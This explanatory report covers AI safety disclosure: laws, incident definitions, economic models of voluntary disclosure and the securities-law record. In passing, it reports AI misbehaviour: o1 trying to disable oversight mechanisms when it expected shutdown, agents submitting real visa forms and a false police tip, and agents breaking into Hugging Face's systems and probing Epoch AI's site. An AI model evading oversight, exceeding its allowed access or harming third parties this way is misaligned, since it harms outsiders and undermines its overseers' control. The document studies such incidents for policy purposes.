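# Voluntary and Mandatory Disclosure of AI Safety and Incident Information

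## What is disclosed about AI safety, to whom, and when is disclosure voluntary?

AI safety disclosure is the release of information about an AI model's dangers by the company that built it. This information covers how the company looks for danger, what its tests found, and what went wrong in testing or in use. Most of the debate concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the models requiring the most computation, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each law defines the group differently. California's law covers anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and it puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

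Disclosure is voluntary unless a law requires it by setting its content, timing or recipient. In the United States, much of it is still voluntary. CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, an explainer from September 2026, found no federal law aimed specifically at frontier developers and no broad duty to make dangerous model behaviour public before it causes concrete harm. A company that sees something alarming in a test may have no clear obligation to publish it unless the event triggers another rule, such as state laws on leaks of personal data.

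### Frameworks, evaluations and incidents

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a given level of risk. One example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first issued in September 2023. A framework mostly describes what the developer plans to do, so readers can check it only by watching what the developer later does.

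An evaluation report describes how a developer tested a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour, and what the developer found. Developers usually publish it in a system card, a document released with the model that describes its tests, limits and safeguards. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor commissioned, quotes one finding from OpenAI's system card for its o1 model. When testers led o1 to believe that its actions were monitored and that pursuing its goal would get it shut down, it tried to deactivate the oversight mechanism 5% of the time.

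An incident report describes something that happened. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test could not load a practice copy of a US government form, so it found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, counts 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed.

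Wei and Heim (2025) found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, they define an incident as an event that caused or could have caused real-world harm, and a near miss as an incident that could have caused harm but did not. They do not claim that their definition would work as a legal rule.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is voluntary guidance from the US federal standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA). "Super intelligence", or SI, is the current administration's term for advanced AI. The guidance centers on the "SI control incident", in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set, whether or not anyone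 outside is affected. A control near-miss is an event that stopped short of this but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

Each definition covers some events that the other does not. The visa applications look like a control incident, as Hoefer argues, because the model crossed from a practice environment into a live one. Under the effects-based definition they would probably be a near miss, since nothing came of them. If an outsider hid instructions in a web page that tricked an agent into stealing money, the theft would clearly be an incident by its effects, but the federal definition would not treat it as primarily a control incident, because an adversary directed the agent. California's statutory term, "critical safety incident", is narrower than either definition.

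The definition of an incident determines how many failures get reported, because most failures do no damage. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. If AI incidents follow a similar pattern, which nobody has yet shown, a reporting system limited to actual harm would miss most of the available evidence about how AI systems fail.

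### Who receives the information

A developer can give any of this information to the public, a government body or other developers. System cards are public. In California, large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services unpublished summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models.

The clearest account of sharing among developers is a proposal, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024). Companies would tell only the government about their training data, computing power and forthcoming models, but would report test results, incidents, near misses and safeguards to the government, other developers and independent experts. A developer would receive reports only if it contributed them, a rule meant to prevent free-riding. Reports sent to rivals would describe the hazardous use but omit the model's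 architecture and training methods. Kolt and colleagues admit that safety information is hard to separate from commercially sensitive information. For example, a new technique for making a model follow instructions is both a safeguard that others should learn about and a commercial advantage that its inventor would like to keep.

The best recipient depends on the information. Publication lets outside researchers check a company's claims, but it also informs rivals and attackers. Confidential reporting to an agency avoids that if the agency can keep the information secret, but it is useful only if the agency can also understand the information and act on it. Kolt and colleagues expect that governments will need considerable time and talent to develop these abilities. NIST, NSA and CISA treat the parties affected by an incident separately from both government and the public. In the visa case,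 the State Department was both an affected party and a government body.

### Content, timing and format

A disclosure rule can specify a report's content, timing or format without specifying all three. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI (since rescinded) required developers to give the federal government "information, reports, or records" about training certain powerful models. As Kolt and colleagues point out, the order did not specify exactly what those reports had to contain or what form they should take.

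Disclosure deadlines differ in length and in when they begin. California allows 15 days from the discovery of a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Federal securities rules give public companies four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident, but that period begins only once the company has judged the incident material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important.

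When a reporting deadline starts can matter more than how long it is. In July 2026 one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected this in late September and notified the department in early October. Hoefer writes that the police objected to the delay of about two months in detection and reporting. Nearly all of that delay came before detection. Even a very short deadline that runs from discovery would not have reduced that part of the delay, but a rule on how closely developers must monitor their agents might have.

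Evaluation reports need a different kind of deadline. The natural trigger is a model's release, and California requires developers to publish a transparency report before deploying a new or substantially modified model. Kolt and colleagues consider tying disclosure to a threshold of capability or risk instead. This would also cover a dangerous model that its developer uses only in-house, though they note that such a threshold may be harder to define than a date.

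Much of the practical value of reporting depends on its format. If one company counts affected test runs and another describes a single episode in prose, a reader may be unable to tell whether they disclosed the same kind of failure. More than 400 people from government, industry, universities and civil society took part in a NIST workshop on the subject. The recommendations included common formats for documenting incidents and consistent terms for classifying them, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

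The three choices interact. Nobody can explain the root cause of a complicated failure within 24 hours, so a short deadline limits what a report can include. For severe incidents, Wei and Heim suggest that a company file a brief first notice soon after discovery and amend it as its investigation proceeds.

### The steps between free choice and compulsion

Disclosure is most voluntary when a company or laboratory publishes because it wants to. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes a case from October 2026 in which AI agents in a test by the evaluation firm Trajectory Labs began probing the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, for answers that did not exist. Both organisations published accounts on the same day, though no rule required them to. Neely notes that both had reputations to think of and that each could be certain the other would publish,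 which suggests that even unprompted disclosure may be made under pressure.

A public pledge is one step closer to mandatory disclosure. Developers made such pledges to the Biden administration, and again at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. A company still chooses whether to disclose, but outsiders can hold it to its promise. Kolt and colleagues propose backing the pledge with a deposit, which each participant would pay up front and recover in instalments for as long as it reports in good faith.

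With a voluntary standard form, someone other than the company decides what makes a good report, and the company decides only whether to file one. The October 2026 federal guidance partly follows this model. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, it asks developers to share information on control incidents and near-misses with NIST and the NSA, and to tell the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible.

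Under a "comply or explain" rule, found in codes of corporate governance, a company must either follow a standard or state publicly why it does not. California's law has a small, similar provision that requires a large developer to send the state a summary of its internal-use risks every three months, unless it specifies another reasonable schedule in writing.

The next step is a duty to report to an agency in confidence. A bill introduced by Congressman Nathaniel Moran would create roughly this kind of duty. According to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, developers would have seven days from discovering dangerous activity to report it to the Department of Commerce, could supplement the report later, and would have protection for sensitive information. The last step is a duty to publish, which already applies to safety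 frameworks and transparency reports in California.

Some disclosure arrangements are hard to classify as either voluntary or mandatory. In October 2026 the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new task force, declared that reporting incidents was a national security duty and not a voluntary act. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that the account of this statement specified neither a way to monitor compliance nor a penalty for ignoring it. The declaration may be nearly as binding as a law for companies that have government contracts or want the administration's goodwill, but it is closer to a request for other companies.

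A single document can also contain both required and voluntary disclosures. A large California developer's system card would include a summary of the model's capabilities, limitations and safety assessments because the state requires one, but the developer might also choose to include an extra experiment on whether the model deceives its overseers. Voluntary disclosures can still create legal liability. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can pursue deceptive practices, which CNA explains could include inaccurate claims about safeguards. California separately allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation when a large developer makes materially false statements about its compliance.

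A company may be legally free to keep quiet about a worrying test but still break the law if it describes the test misleadingly. Cautious lawyers are therefore likely to advise saying less. Even a truthful report carries some legal risk because, as Hoefer observes, a candid account of what engineers knew and when is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next failure. Making disclosure mandatory does not remove the problem. Kolt and colleagues warn that a duty to disclose test results could lead some developers to test less rigorously.

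### What developers know and governments do not

Disclosure matters more because governments mostly cannot get this information themselves. Developers run the tests, hold the logs and know what they are training. As an example of the consequences, Kolt and colleagues note that early drafts of the European Union's AI Act did not address foundation models, the general-purpose models on which current AI products run. Developers have not voluntarily disclosed enough to make up for governments' lack of access. Bommasani and colleagues cite the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores major developers using reports they submit. The average score was 31% for openness about how they reduce risks and 15% for openness about their models' effects once in use.

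If governments require disclosure immediately, they may ask for the wrong information, because legislators who do not know how AI systems fail do not know what to ask for. Early choices also tend to stick. Data breach laws had this problem. Some US states exempted encrypted data from their notification rules, and companies then did not report breaches in which thieves had also taken the encryption key. Until each state changed its rule, companies could comply and leave customers uninformed. States that closed the loophole saw consumer complaints about data breaches fall by 13.1%, according to research cited by Wei and Heim. Neely thinks that practice should come before regulation and usually has. For example, insurers were funding ship inspections through Lloyd's Register decades before governments regulated shipping.

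Until the law requires disclosure, the public learns only what someone chooses to reveal or happens to discover. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from an AI governance think tank, identifies gaps in the existing reporting regimes. It attributes public knowledge of the year's incidents to independent research and to disclosures by AI firms, companies their agents had breached, and government evaluators. Bommasani and colleagues cite the precedent of ExxonMobil, whose researchers modelled global warming well while the company publicly called such projections uncertain. They also note that nearly a decade passed between Volvo's introduction of the three-point seat belt in 1959 and the federal requirement in 1968, and they doubt there will be time for such a long debate about AI.

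*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, calls this an "evidence dilemma", since acting too soon may entrench ineffective policies and acting too late may leave society open to serious harm. California's law is meant to ease the dilemma by requiring disclosure first, so that later rules can rest on evidence. But the state still has to decide early on which disclosures to require. When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, California officials said that the event fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, while OpenAI did notify the European authorities, as GovAI recounts. Someone who favours waiting can take this as proof that California set its threshold before anyone knew which events would matter. In response, supporters of early action can argue that amending a threshold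 is easier than enacting one, and that the gap could not have been identified without a threshold in place.

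## Would firms disclose enough if nothing compelled them?

Unravelling is the economic argument that companies would disclose nearly everything about their products even if no law required it. It responds to the lemons problem, in which buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones, so everything sells at the same price and sellers of bad products have good reason to keep quiet. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, showed why keeping quiet may not help them.

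His example is a box that could hold anything from 0 to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may not lie about it, but may say as little as he likes. If he says nothing, a sensible buyer concludes that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have said "at least three" and charged for three. If he says "at least six", the buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". The buyer always assumes the lowest number the statement allows, so the seller does best by giving the true number.

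### How silence unravels

The same reasoning applies to a group of companies. Suppose their quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, each company knows its own quality and can prove it for free, and buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. If no company disclosed its quality, buyers would pay 50 for each, so every company above 50 would gain by disclosing. Once those companies have disclosed, the silent ones lie between 0 and 50 and average 25, so the companies between 25 and 50 gain by disclosing too. The average of the silent group falls to 12.5, then to 6.25, and so on until only a company at zero has nothing to gain by disclosing.

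Let T be the cut-off below which companies stay silent. Buyers pay T/2 for a silent company, the average for that group. A company at the cut-off must do equally well whether it discloses or stays silent, so T = T/2, which holds only if T = 0.

Grossman derived this result for a monopolist who will never meet the buyer again, a case he chose because it gives the seller the most reason to mislead. He concluded that where disclosure is free, a law compelling it adds nothing to a law against lying. But he urged "extreme caution" about that conclusion when disclosure has a cost or affects other people.

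Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result with a salesman who holds several pieces of data and can hide any of them but falsify none. The buyer assumes that whatever the salesman hides is unfavourable, so the salesman discloses everything. This result depends on a strong assumption, which Milgrom made explicit, that the buyer can detect when the salesman is holding something back, as if the buyer could check the statement "I have reported everything I know".

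There is some evidence that unravelling happens in practice. In the 1890s, American streetcar companies raised money from distant investors, and no law required them to publish their earnings. In March 1895 a leading financial newspaper, the *Commercial & Financial Chronicle*, started a quarterly supplement about these companies. Bourveau, Breuer and Stoumbos (2020), in *Learning to Disclose*, found that about 75% of the companies disclosed their earnings in the first supplement and almost all of them did by the eighth, in November 1896. Each quarter, the companies that started disclosing were the better ones among those that had not yet done so, as the theory predicts.

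Bourveau and colleagues attribute the delay to learning. A company that thinks its rivals disclose at random will disclose only if it is above average. If it realises that all above-average companies will disclose, it will also do so when it is somewhat below average, and each further step of reasoning lowers the cut-off. A model that allowed for these differences in reasoning fitted the data better than one in which every company reasoned perfectly from the start. Bourveau and colleagues acknowledge that other models of learning could produce the same pattern and that the findings may not generalise.

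Conditions in the streetcar case were unusually favourable to disclosure. Investors knew that every company had an earnings figure. The newspaper's subscribers, not the companies, paid the direct costs of disclosure. The newspaper tried to be accurate and listed companies even when it had no earnings for them, so readers could see which companies' figures were missing. Few of these conditions apply to AI developers today.

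### When disclosure has a cost

Unravelling fails if disclosure costs something. Robert Verrecchia published the standard model of this in 1983, and Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, derives a simple version. Let the cost be c, whatever the news. A company of quality x that speaks ends up with x − c, while a silent company gets the average of the silent group, which is still T/2. The company at the cut-off does equally well either way:

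T − c = T/2, so T = 2c.

When disclosure costs c = 10, the cut-off is 20. Companies with quality below 20 stay silent, and buyers value each of them at 10. This undervalues a company of quality 15, but it still stays silent because proving its quality would leave it with only 15 − 10 = 5. If the cost reaches 50, no company discloses.

Buyers judge the silent group correctly on average, but they can't tell a company at 2 from a company at 18. This might not matter much to an investor who holds shares in many companies, but it would matter a great deal to someone trying to prevent accidents, because the companies that most need attention are somewhere in that group.

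AI developers have clear reasons to withhold information. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) examines the models that developers use for their own research. Disclosing how much computing power goes to these models also reveals something about a developer's research strategy. Explaining how an internal model relates to public ones may alert rivals to a new training run well before release. Admitting that a model works for long periods with little human oversight could attract regulators' attention or bad publicity.

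These examples show that assuming a single fixed disclosure cost is too simple, because alarming news probably costs more to disclose than reassuring news. The cut-off of 2c may therefore understate how much companies withhold. Disclosure also depends on how rivals would react. Smith's slides distinguish between good news that discourages competitors, such as a private technical advance, and good news that encourages them, such as strong demand for a common product. Companies tend to publish the discouraging kind and withhold the encouraging kind. An AI developer's striking test result could be either, since it could persuade rivals that they have lost or that they should spend more.

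Companies should voluntarily disclose more if disclosure costs them less. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers tell auditors and regulators about a model's family first and publish the information after a short delay. Better measurement may also help. Richarson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, cites a later result of Verrecchia's that more precise information lowers the cut-off for disclosure, because withholding it hurts the company more. If this holds for AI, reliable safety tests would lead to voluntary reports that vague tests do not.

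### When there may be nothing to disclose

Firms may also stay silent when disclosure is free. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that would move the share price but not affect future earnings. In his model, which Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon developed further in 1988, managers sometimes have no information and cannot prove that they have none, so investors cannot tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news.

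Let p be the probability that a company has information about its quality. A share 1 − p of companies know nothing and say nothing, and their quality averages 50. Among the informed companies, those below the cut-off T stay silent on purpose. They make up p × T/100 of all companies, with an average quality of T/2. Buyers cannot tell the two groups apart, so they pay the weighted average for silence:

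P = [(1 − p) × 50 + p × (T/100) × (T/2)] / [(1 − p) + p × T/100].

An informed company at the cut-off must be indifferent between speaking, which earns it T, and silence, which earns it P. Setting P equal to T and multiplying out gives

(1 − p)(T − 50) + pT²/200 = 0,

and the positive solution is

T = 100(√(1 − p) − (1 − p))/p.

The same formula also gives the share of companies that are silent and the share of those that are hiding something.

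| Chance that a company has information (p) | Cut-off for speaking (T) | Companies that stay silent | Silent companies that are hiding something |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41 | 71% | 29% |
| 90% | 24 | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | 9 | 10% | 90% |

A small doubt about whether a company has any information is enough to stop the unravelling. Even if 99% of companies have information, those with a quality below 9 can stay silent. The doubt also leads buyers to overvalue the worst companies by more than a disclosure cost does. If 50% of companies have information, buyers pay 41 for a silent company whose true quality is 5. Companies that have no information lose out, because they are worth 50 on average but also receive 41.

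A test that sometimes fails to give an answer has the same effect. In an example from *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a seller tests a product, announces good results and says nothing about bad ones. Because the test is occasionally inconclusive, buyers cannot tell whether his silence means a bad result or an inconclusive one. AI developers can hide bad evaluation results in a similar way when those results depend heavily on how the tester set up the evaluation.

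### Why incidents are easy to hide

An evaluation report is fairly close to Grossman's box of apples. When a developer releases a major model, outsiders expect it to have run tests, and they will notice if no system card appears. But nobody expects an incident on any particular date. If a developer reports nothing for three months, there may have been no incident, its monitoring may have missed one, or it may have decided not to disclose one it knows about. Outsiders cannot tell which, as in Dye's model.

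Voluntary disclosure is in some ways even less likely for incidents than in the model. The uninformed companies in the model are average, but a developer that had no incidents is better than average, so a developer that hides its incidents gains more from being mistaken for one. Unravelling also begins with the best companies proving how good they are, and a developer with a clean record can't prove it by publishing something. It would have to let someone else inspect its logs.

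Suppose that one developer in ten has a serious incident in a given quarter and none of them reports it. An outsider who hears nothing from a developer puts the chance that it had an incident at 10%. Reporting an incident would raise that estimate to 100%, so no developer with an incident gains by speaking first. Developers without incidents cannot start the unravelling either, so everyone can stay silent indefinitely.

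A report from someone else can prompt a firm to disclose, because outsiders then know there is something to explain. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, recount that Hugging Face disclosed the July 2026 breach of its systems on 16 July, and that OpenAI identified its own models as the cause five days later. The case shows how a victim's announcement can leave a developer with much less to gain from silence, though it does not show that OpenAI would otherwise have kept quiet. Dye and Sridharan (1995), in *Industry-Wide Disclosure Dynamics*, give an older example from banking. Citibank revealed how much of its Third World lending was in default, and other banks then made comparable disclosures. One explanation is that investors now knew such figures existed and could ask other banks for theirs.

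These models leave out some reasons to be candid. Smith notes in a slide deck that managers disclose bad news more often than voluntary disclosure models can explain. Managers may want a reputation for being forthcoming, or fear lawsuits if they delay. AI developers have similar motives, and some of them employ people who care about safety for its own sake. But these motives vary from company to company, so the record they produce is uneven. Regulators who treat a voluntary period as a trial can learn a good deal about what a useful report looks like. They should be much more careful about using the number of reports to estimate the number of incidents, because the missing reports are not missing at random.

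### Benefits to people who are not buyers

In each of these models, a company loses money by staying silent because buyers pay less for a product when they fear the worst. People who buy nothing from the company can't put this pressure on it. Arnold and Llerena describe Hugging Face as an uninvolved third party in the July breach, which harmed it before OpenAI had finished testing the models. Even if Hugging Face had disliked how little OpenAI had said about its test environments, it could not have responded beforehand by paying less.

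Securities lawyers have long argued that firms may disclose too little when others get the benefit. John Coffee set out the modern case for mandatory disclosure in 1984. *Voluntary Disclosure for Primary Securities Offerings* (Schwartz, 2020) illustrates the problem with McDonald's, which sells many soft drinks and so presumably knows things that would help investors value Coca-Cola. McDonald's will not collect and publish this information, because it would pay all the costs and Coca-Cola's investors would get all the benefit.

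Disclosure can benefit the public while harming the company that discloses. *Making a Market for Corporate Disclosure* (Haeberle and Henderson, 2018) gives the example of Apple publishing detailed iPad sales. Samsung and new entrants could use the figures to compete, which would be bad for Apple but probably good for the public, who might get lower prices and more choice. Company information also matters to people concerned with labour, the environment or taxes. In principle, all of these people could pay the company to disclose, but there are too many of them, each with too little at stake, to organise the payment.

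A frontier developer's incident report could likewise benefit many separate parties. Other developers could check their own test environments for the same weakness, and the operators of websites that agents might attack could prepare. Suppose publishing a report would cost its developer 10, bring it 4 in goodwill and save everyone else 30. Society would gain 24, but the developer would lose 6. Customers' scepticism, however strong, would not correct this unless they also cared about the 30 saved by others.

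Coffee's other argument for mandates is that managers have their own interests and may hide facts that embarrass them, even when shareholders would be better off knowing. Haeberle and Henderson give the example of political donations, whose disclosure might not harm the company but could hurt the executives who chose them. Something similar is likely in AI, where the person deciding whether to publish a failure may also have approved the test that failed. But this argument is mostly about protecting a company's owners, so it would justify a duty to inform the board or shareholders more readily than a duty to inform the public.

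Of the traditional arguments for mandatory disclosure, the one based on accurate share prices applies least well to AI safety. Accurate prices direct capital towards promising companies and help shareholders discipline managers. But a share price reflects a danger only to the extent that investors expect the company to pay for it. If the victims of an accident could not identify the developer responsible, or if the damage exceeded the developer's assets, an accurate price would leave out much of the harm.

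A mandate is harder to justify when the people at risk can bargain directly with the developer. Schwartz thinks that both of Coffee's grounds for mandatory disclosure matter mainly when investors trade shares among themselves, and much less when a company first sells shares, because the company must then satisfy the buyers. By the same reasoning, a bank licensing a model can refuse to sign until it gets the test results it wants, but bystanders can't do this because they have no contract with the developer.

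Publication can also harm third parties. Charnock and colleagues warn that if a developer disclosed a large shift of computing power towards internal research, its rivals might feel compelled to speed up their own. When deciding whether to publish, the developer ignores such harms to others as well as the benefits. The argument from third-party effects therefore supports requiring developers to tell someone who can use the information, but not necessarily the public.

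### Comparability and credibility

A company that discloses voluntarily also chooses what to measure. Milgrom studied a version of his sales model in which the buyer can take in only a few of the available facts, so the salesman reports the most favourable ones. The buyer knows this and assumes the rest are no better than the worst fact he has heard. He is not fooled, but he does not learn what the other facts are.

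System cards raise the same problem. A developer may have run hundreds of tests, and few readers could absorb them all. If one developer selects its five best results and another selects a different five, readers can't use them to compare the safety of the developers' models. Charnock and colleagues observe that no standard procedure exists for reporting on models that developers use internally. Any one developer has little reason to create a standard, since most of the benefit goes to readers and some to competitors who score better.

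A common list of tests removes companies' choice of which tests to report, and it does not have to come from a legislature. The *Chronicle*, a commercial publication, let streetcar investors compare companies in one place and showed which ones had supplied no earnings figures. A law becomes more useful when companies refuse to fill in a voluntary form or agree on one that makes them all look good.

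Unravelling also assumes that statements are true and that buyers can check them. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can verify, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which nobody can. "Our model is safe" resembles the doctor's claim. A report that the model tried to disable its monitoring in 3 of 200 runs is closer to the weight of the diamond, provided that someone outside the company can see the runs. Charnock and colleagues describe an outside check in which a researcher from the evaluation organisation METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic's own description of the systems could not have given the same assurance.

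Laws against fraud make disclosures more believable, although Haeberle and Henderson note that these laws also deter some truthful disclosures. Grossman considers warranties as another solution. A lawyer who cannot prove her skill can signal it by offering to charge $10,000 if she wins and only $1,000 if she loses. Companies could in principle guarantee their AI models in the same way. But a warranty compensates only the customer, and only up to the amount the company can pay, so it works well for a faulty customer service agent but badly for an attack on a stranger's network or a catastrophe.

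In a footnote, Grossman gives another reason to require disclosure. His result assumes that the buyer knows what to ask. A house can have so many possible defects that a buyer may not know where to begin, and requiring the seller to reveal known defects takes less effort than asking about each possible one. AI incidents often raise the same problem, because the valuable reports concern failures that nobody had thought of.

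Grossman feared, however, that under broad duties, sellers who could be sued over any omission would disclose so much information, much of it irrelevant, that buyers could no longer find what mattered. Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel raised a related concern in a *Virginia Law Review* article on mandatory securities disclosure. In Haeberle and Henderson's summary of the sceptical position, government rules may lead to as much excess disclosure as free choice leads to secrecy, and interest groups may shape those rules. These concerns are a reason to test a list of required items before making it final, but they do not rebut the argument about third parties.

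### The incentive not to test

The most important objection to mandates is that a company can avoid revealing bad results by not looking for them. Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite analysed this problem in 1985, as did Steven Shavell in 1994. The 0 to 100 example shows how it arises.

Now suppose that companies learn their own quality only by running a test, which costs 2, and that buyers cannot see whether a company has tested. If disclosure is voluntary and buyers believe that nobody tests, they pay every company 50. A company could then test in private and publish the result only if it is above 50. Half the time it would publish and receive 75 on average, and half the time it would stay silent and receive 50. Its average would be 62.5, or 60.5 after paying for the test, which is more than the 50 it would receive without testing. Buyers can work this out too, so they start to treat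 silence as a sign of a bad result, and the unravelling begins again.

Now suppose the law requires companies to publish any result they have. A company that tests receives 50 on average, or 48 after paying for the test. A company that does not test can truthfully say it has no results. Buyers believe it because hiding a result would be illegal, so they pay 50. No company tests, and buyers learn nothing from a rule meant to inform them. The incentive to avoid testing is even stronger if a bad result also leads to an investigation or a delayed release.

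The objection is probably weaker for AI than this arithmetic implies, because developers also test models to learn whether they work, not only to impress buyers. Many capability tests reveal both commercially useful abilities and dangerous ones. The danger is greater for tests that mainly produce bad news, such as a long search for signs that a model deceives its overseers. A developer might drop such a test or give it to a small team for a week.

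Arnold and Llerena explain how a reporting law could discourage developers from looking for risks. If a developer must report only what it finds in a risk assessment, and no rule specifies what the assessment must include, the developer gains by doing a weak one or none at all. They also point out that voluntary reporting has a similar bias, because companies that volunteer information receive more scrutiny than companies that do not cooperate. Leaving disclosure voluntary therefore does not remove the disincentive to look for risks.

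Arnold and Llerena propose minimum requirements. If every developer has to run certain tests, none can lawfully answer "we have no results", and the case of the untested company that earned 50 in the example no longer arises. They also favour periodic reports, as does METR. Reports due on fixed dates don't give developers a reason to rush their assessments before a launch, as reports tied to releases do. Charnock and colleagues propose something similar for internal models, with benchmark scores reported at every major update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. Arnold and Llerena would also let companies submit some findings in anonymous or combined form, so that developers that look hard for problems don't suffer for finding them.

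Minimum requirements are difficult to write well. Charnock and colleagues note that demanding tests of AI agents are hard to run reliably and require careful choices of method, and that the benchmarks they recommend may soon be too easy for the best models. A law that named those benchmarks could compel developers to run tests that no longer reveal anything. A developer could also run a required test without trying hard to bring out the dangerous behaviour, and an outsider could not tell from the score. A regulator would need the power to update the required tests or the right to inspect how developers run them, and preferably both.

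Periodic reports can also help with hidden incidents if developers must file them even when they have nothing to report. A developer hiding an incident would then have to lie in writing, which is riskier than staying silent. But developers can report only the incidents they notice. If a developer barely monitors its agents, its statement that no incidents occurred can be honest but useless, so the minimum requirements would have to cover monitoring as well as testing.

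## Did compulsory disclosure improve on voluntary disclosure in securities markets?

American securities markets offer the longest record of what happens when disclosure becomes compulsory. Before 1933, no general federal law specified what companies had to tell investors. Congress passed the Securities Act of 1933, which governs the sale of new shares and bonds, and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which requires companies listed on an exchange to keep reporting afterwards. The 1934 Act also created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which sets and enforces the rules.

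Economists have argued since the 1960s about whether compulsory disclosure benefited investors. The evidence from the 1930s is weak and depends heavily on the method used. The evidence from later extensions of the rules to smaller companies is stronger, but it also shows that many companies left the market to avoid the rules.

### What companies disclosed before the Acts

Zhao, Li and Xu, in *Does Securities Regulation Matter?*, used a 1934 investors' manual to find what 523 companies on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) had published in their latest annual accounts. They scored each company on its income statement, balance sheet and auditor's standing, and on how cautiously it valued intangible assets. The table shows the share of companies that disclosed certain items.

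| Item | All companies | Best-scoring tenth | Worst-scoring tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depreciation expense | 91.4% | 96.2% | 74.1% |
| Sales | 61.8% | 90.6% | 37.0% |
| Tax expense | 59.1% | 84.9% | 40.7% |
| Intangible assets | 56.0% | 84.9% | 24.1% |
| Cost of sales | 45.5% | 79.2% | 22.2% |

Almost every company published something, but fewer than half gave their cost of sales, which investors need to work out how much a company earns on each dollar of goods sold. About 6% of all companies, and 22% of the worst-scoring tenth, had no auditor.

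Companies that had recently issued shares tended to disclose more, and older companies less. This fits the theory of unravelling, because a company that isn't raising money loses little when investors assume the worst about it. Company size made no detectable difference.

The NYSE had its own disclosure rules, the strictest of the time, but companies could get around them by having their securities traded as "unlisted" on another exchange, without supplying any information themselves. In November 1933, 82% of the securities on the New York Curb Exchange, the country's second largest, were unlisted.

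The NYSE may not have enforced its rules seriously either. New listings rose from 300 in 1926 to 759 in the first nine months of 1929, while the committee that vetted them still had eight members and a small staff. The committee knew that Kreuger and Toll, a Swedish holding company, had reserved the right to swap the assets backing its bonds, but did not investigate. The company replaced French bonds worth at least $24.5 million with Yugoslav ones worth about $10 million.

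Between 1911 and 1933, 47 states passed "blue sky" laws against securities fraud, but sellers could evade them by dealing by mail from another state. The laws also seldom led to disclosure that the public could read.

### What the Acts changed

The 1933 Act required companies selling new securities to disclose what underwriters and promoters were earning and what insiders stood to gain. The 1934 Act adopted many of the NYSE's rules and fixed the content, timing and frequency of reports. It also made companies publish facts they had treated as private, such as managers' pay and the holdings of major shareholders.

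Officers who hid or misstated material facts could now face civil liability, and the company bore the burden of proof. The SEC acted quickly. By June 1938 it had started 290 cases, which ended with permanent orders against 486 firms and individuals.

A comparison of markets before and after the Acts therefore measures the combined effect of disclosure rules, liability and policing. It cannot show what disclosure rules would have achieved on their own.

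### The early studies and their critics

In 1964, George Stigler made the first influential attempt to measure the benefit of compulsory disclosure. He compared new share issues from 1923–28 with new issues from 1949–55, tracking each share's price relative to the market for up to five years. In both periods, new shares fell by about a fifth relative to the market in their first year. Stigler concluded that the SEC's review of new issues had done little for investors.

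A depression and a world war separated his two periods, and much besides the law had changed. Average returns are also a poor test of disclosure. If buyers in the 1920s distrusted secretive companies and paid less for their shares, as the unravelling argument predicts, their returns would have been about the same as under a disclosure law. The law could still have helped investors tell one company from another.

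Several studies, including Stigler's, found that returns varied less after the Acts. Stigler and others thought the law had kept small, risky companies out of public markets, leaving investors with a safer but narrower choice. Irwin Friend and Edward Herman, who replied to Stigler in the same year, thought investors had become better at valuing shares. The fall in variation fits either explanation, and the disagreement remained unresolved.

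George Benston used a better comparison in 1973. The 1934 Act covered every NYSE company, but 193 companies in his sample had not been disclosing their sales, so the Act should have affected them more than companies that already did. Benston found no significant difference in how the two groups' shares performed after the Act and concluded that the disclosure requirement had not measurably benefited investors.

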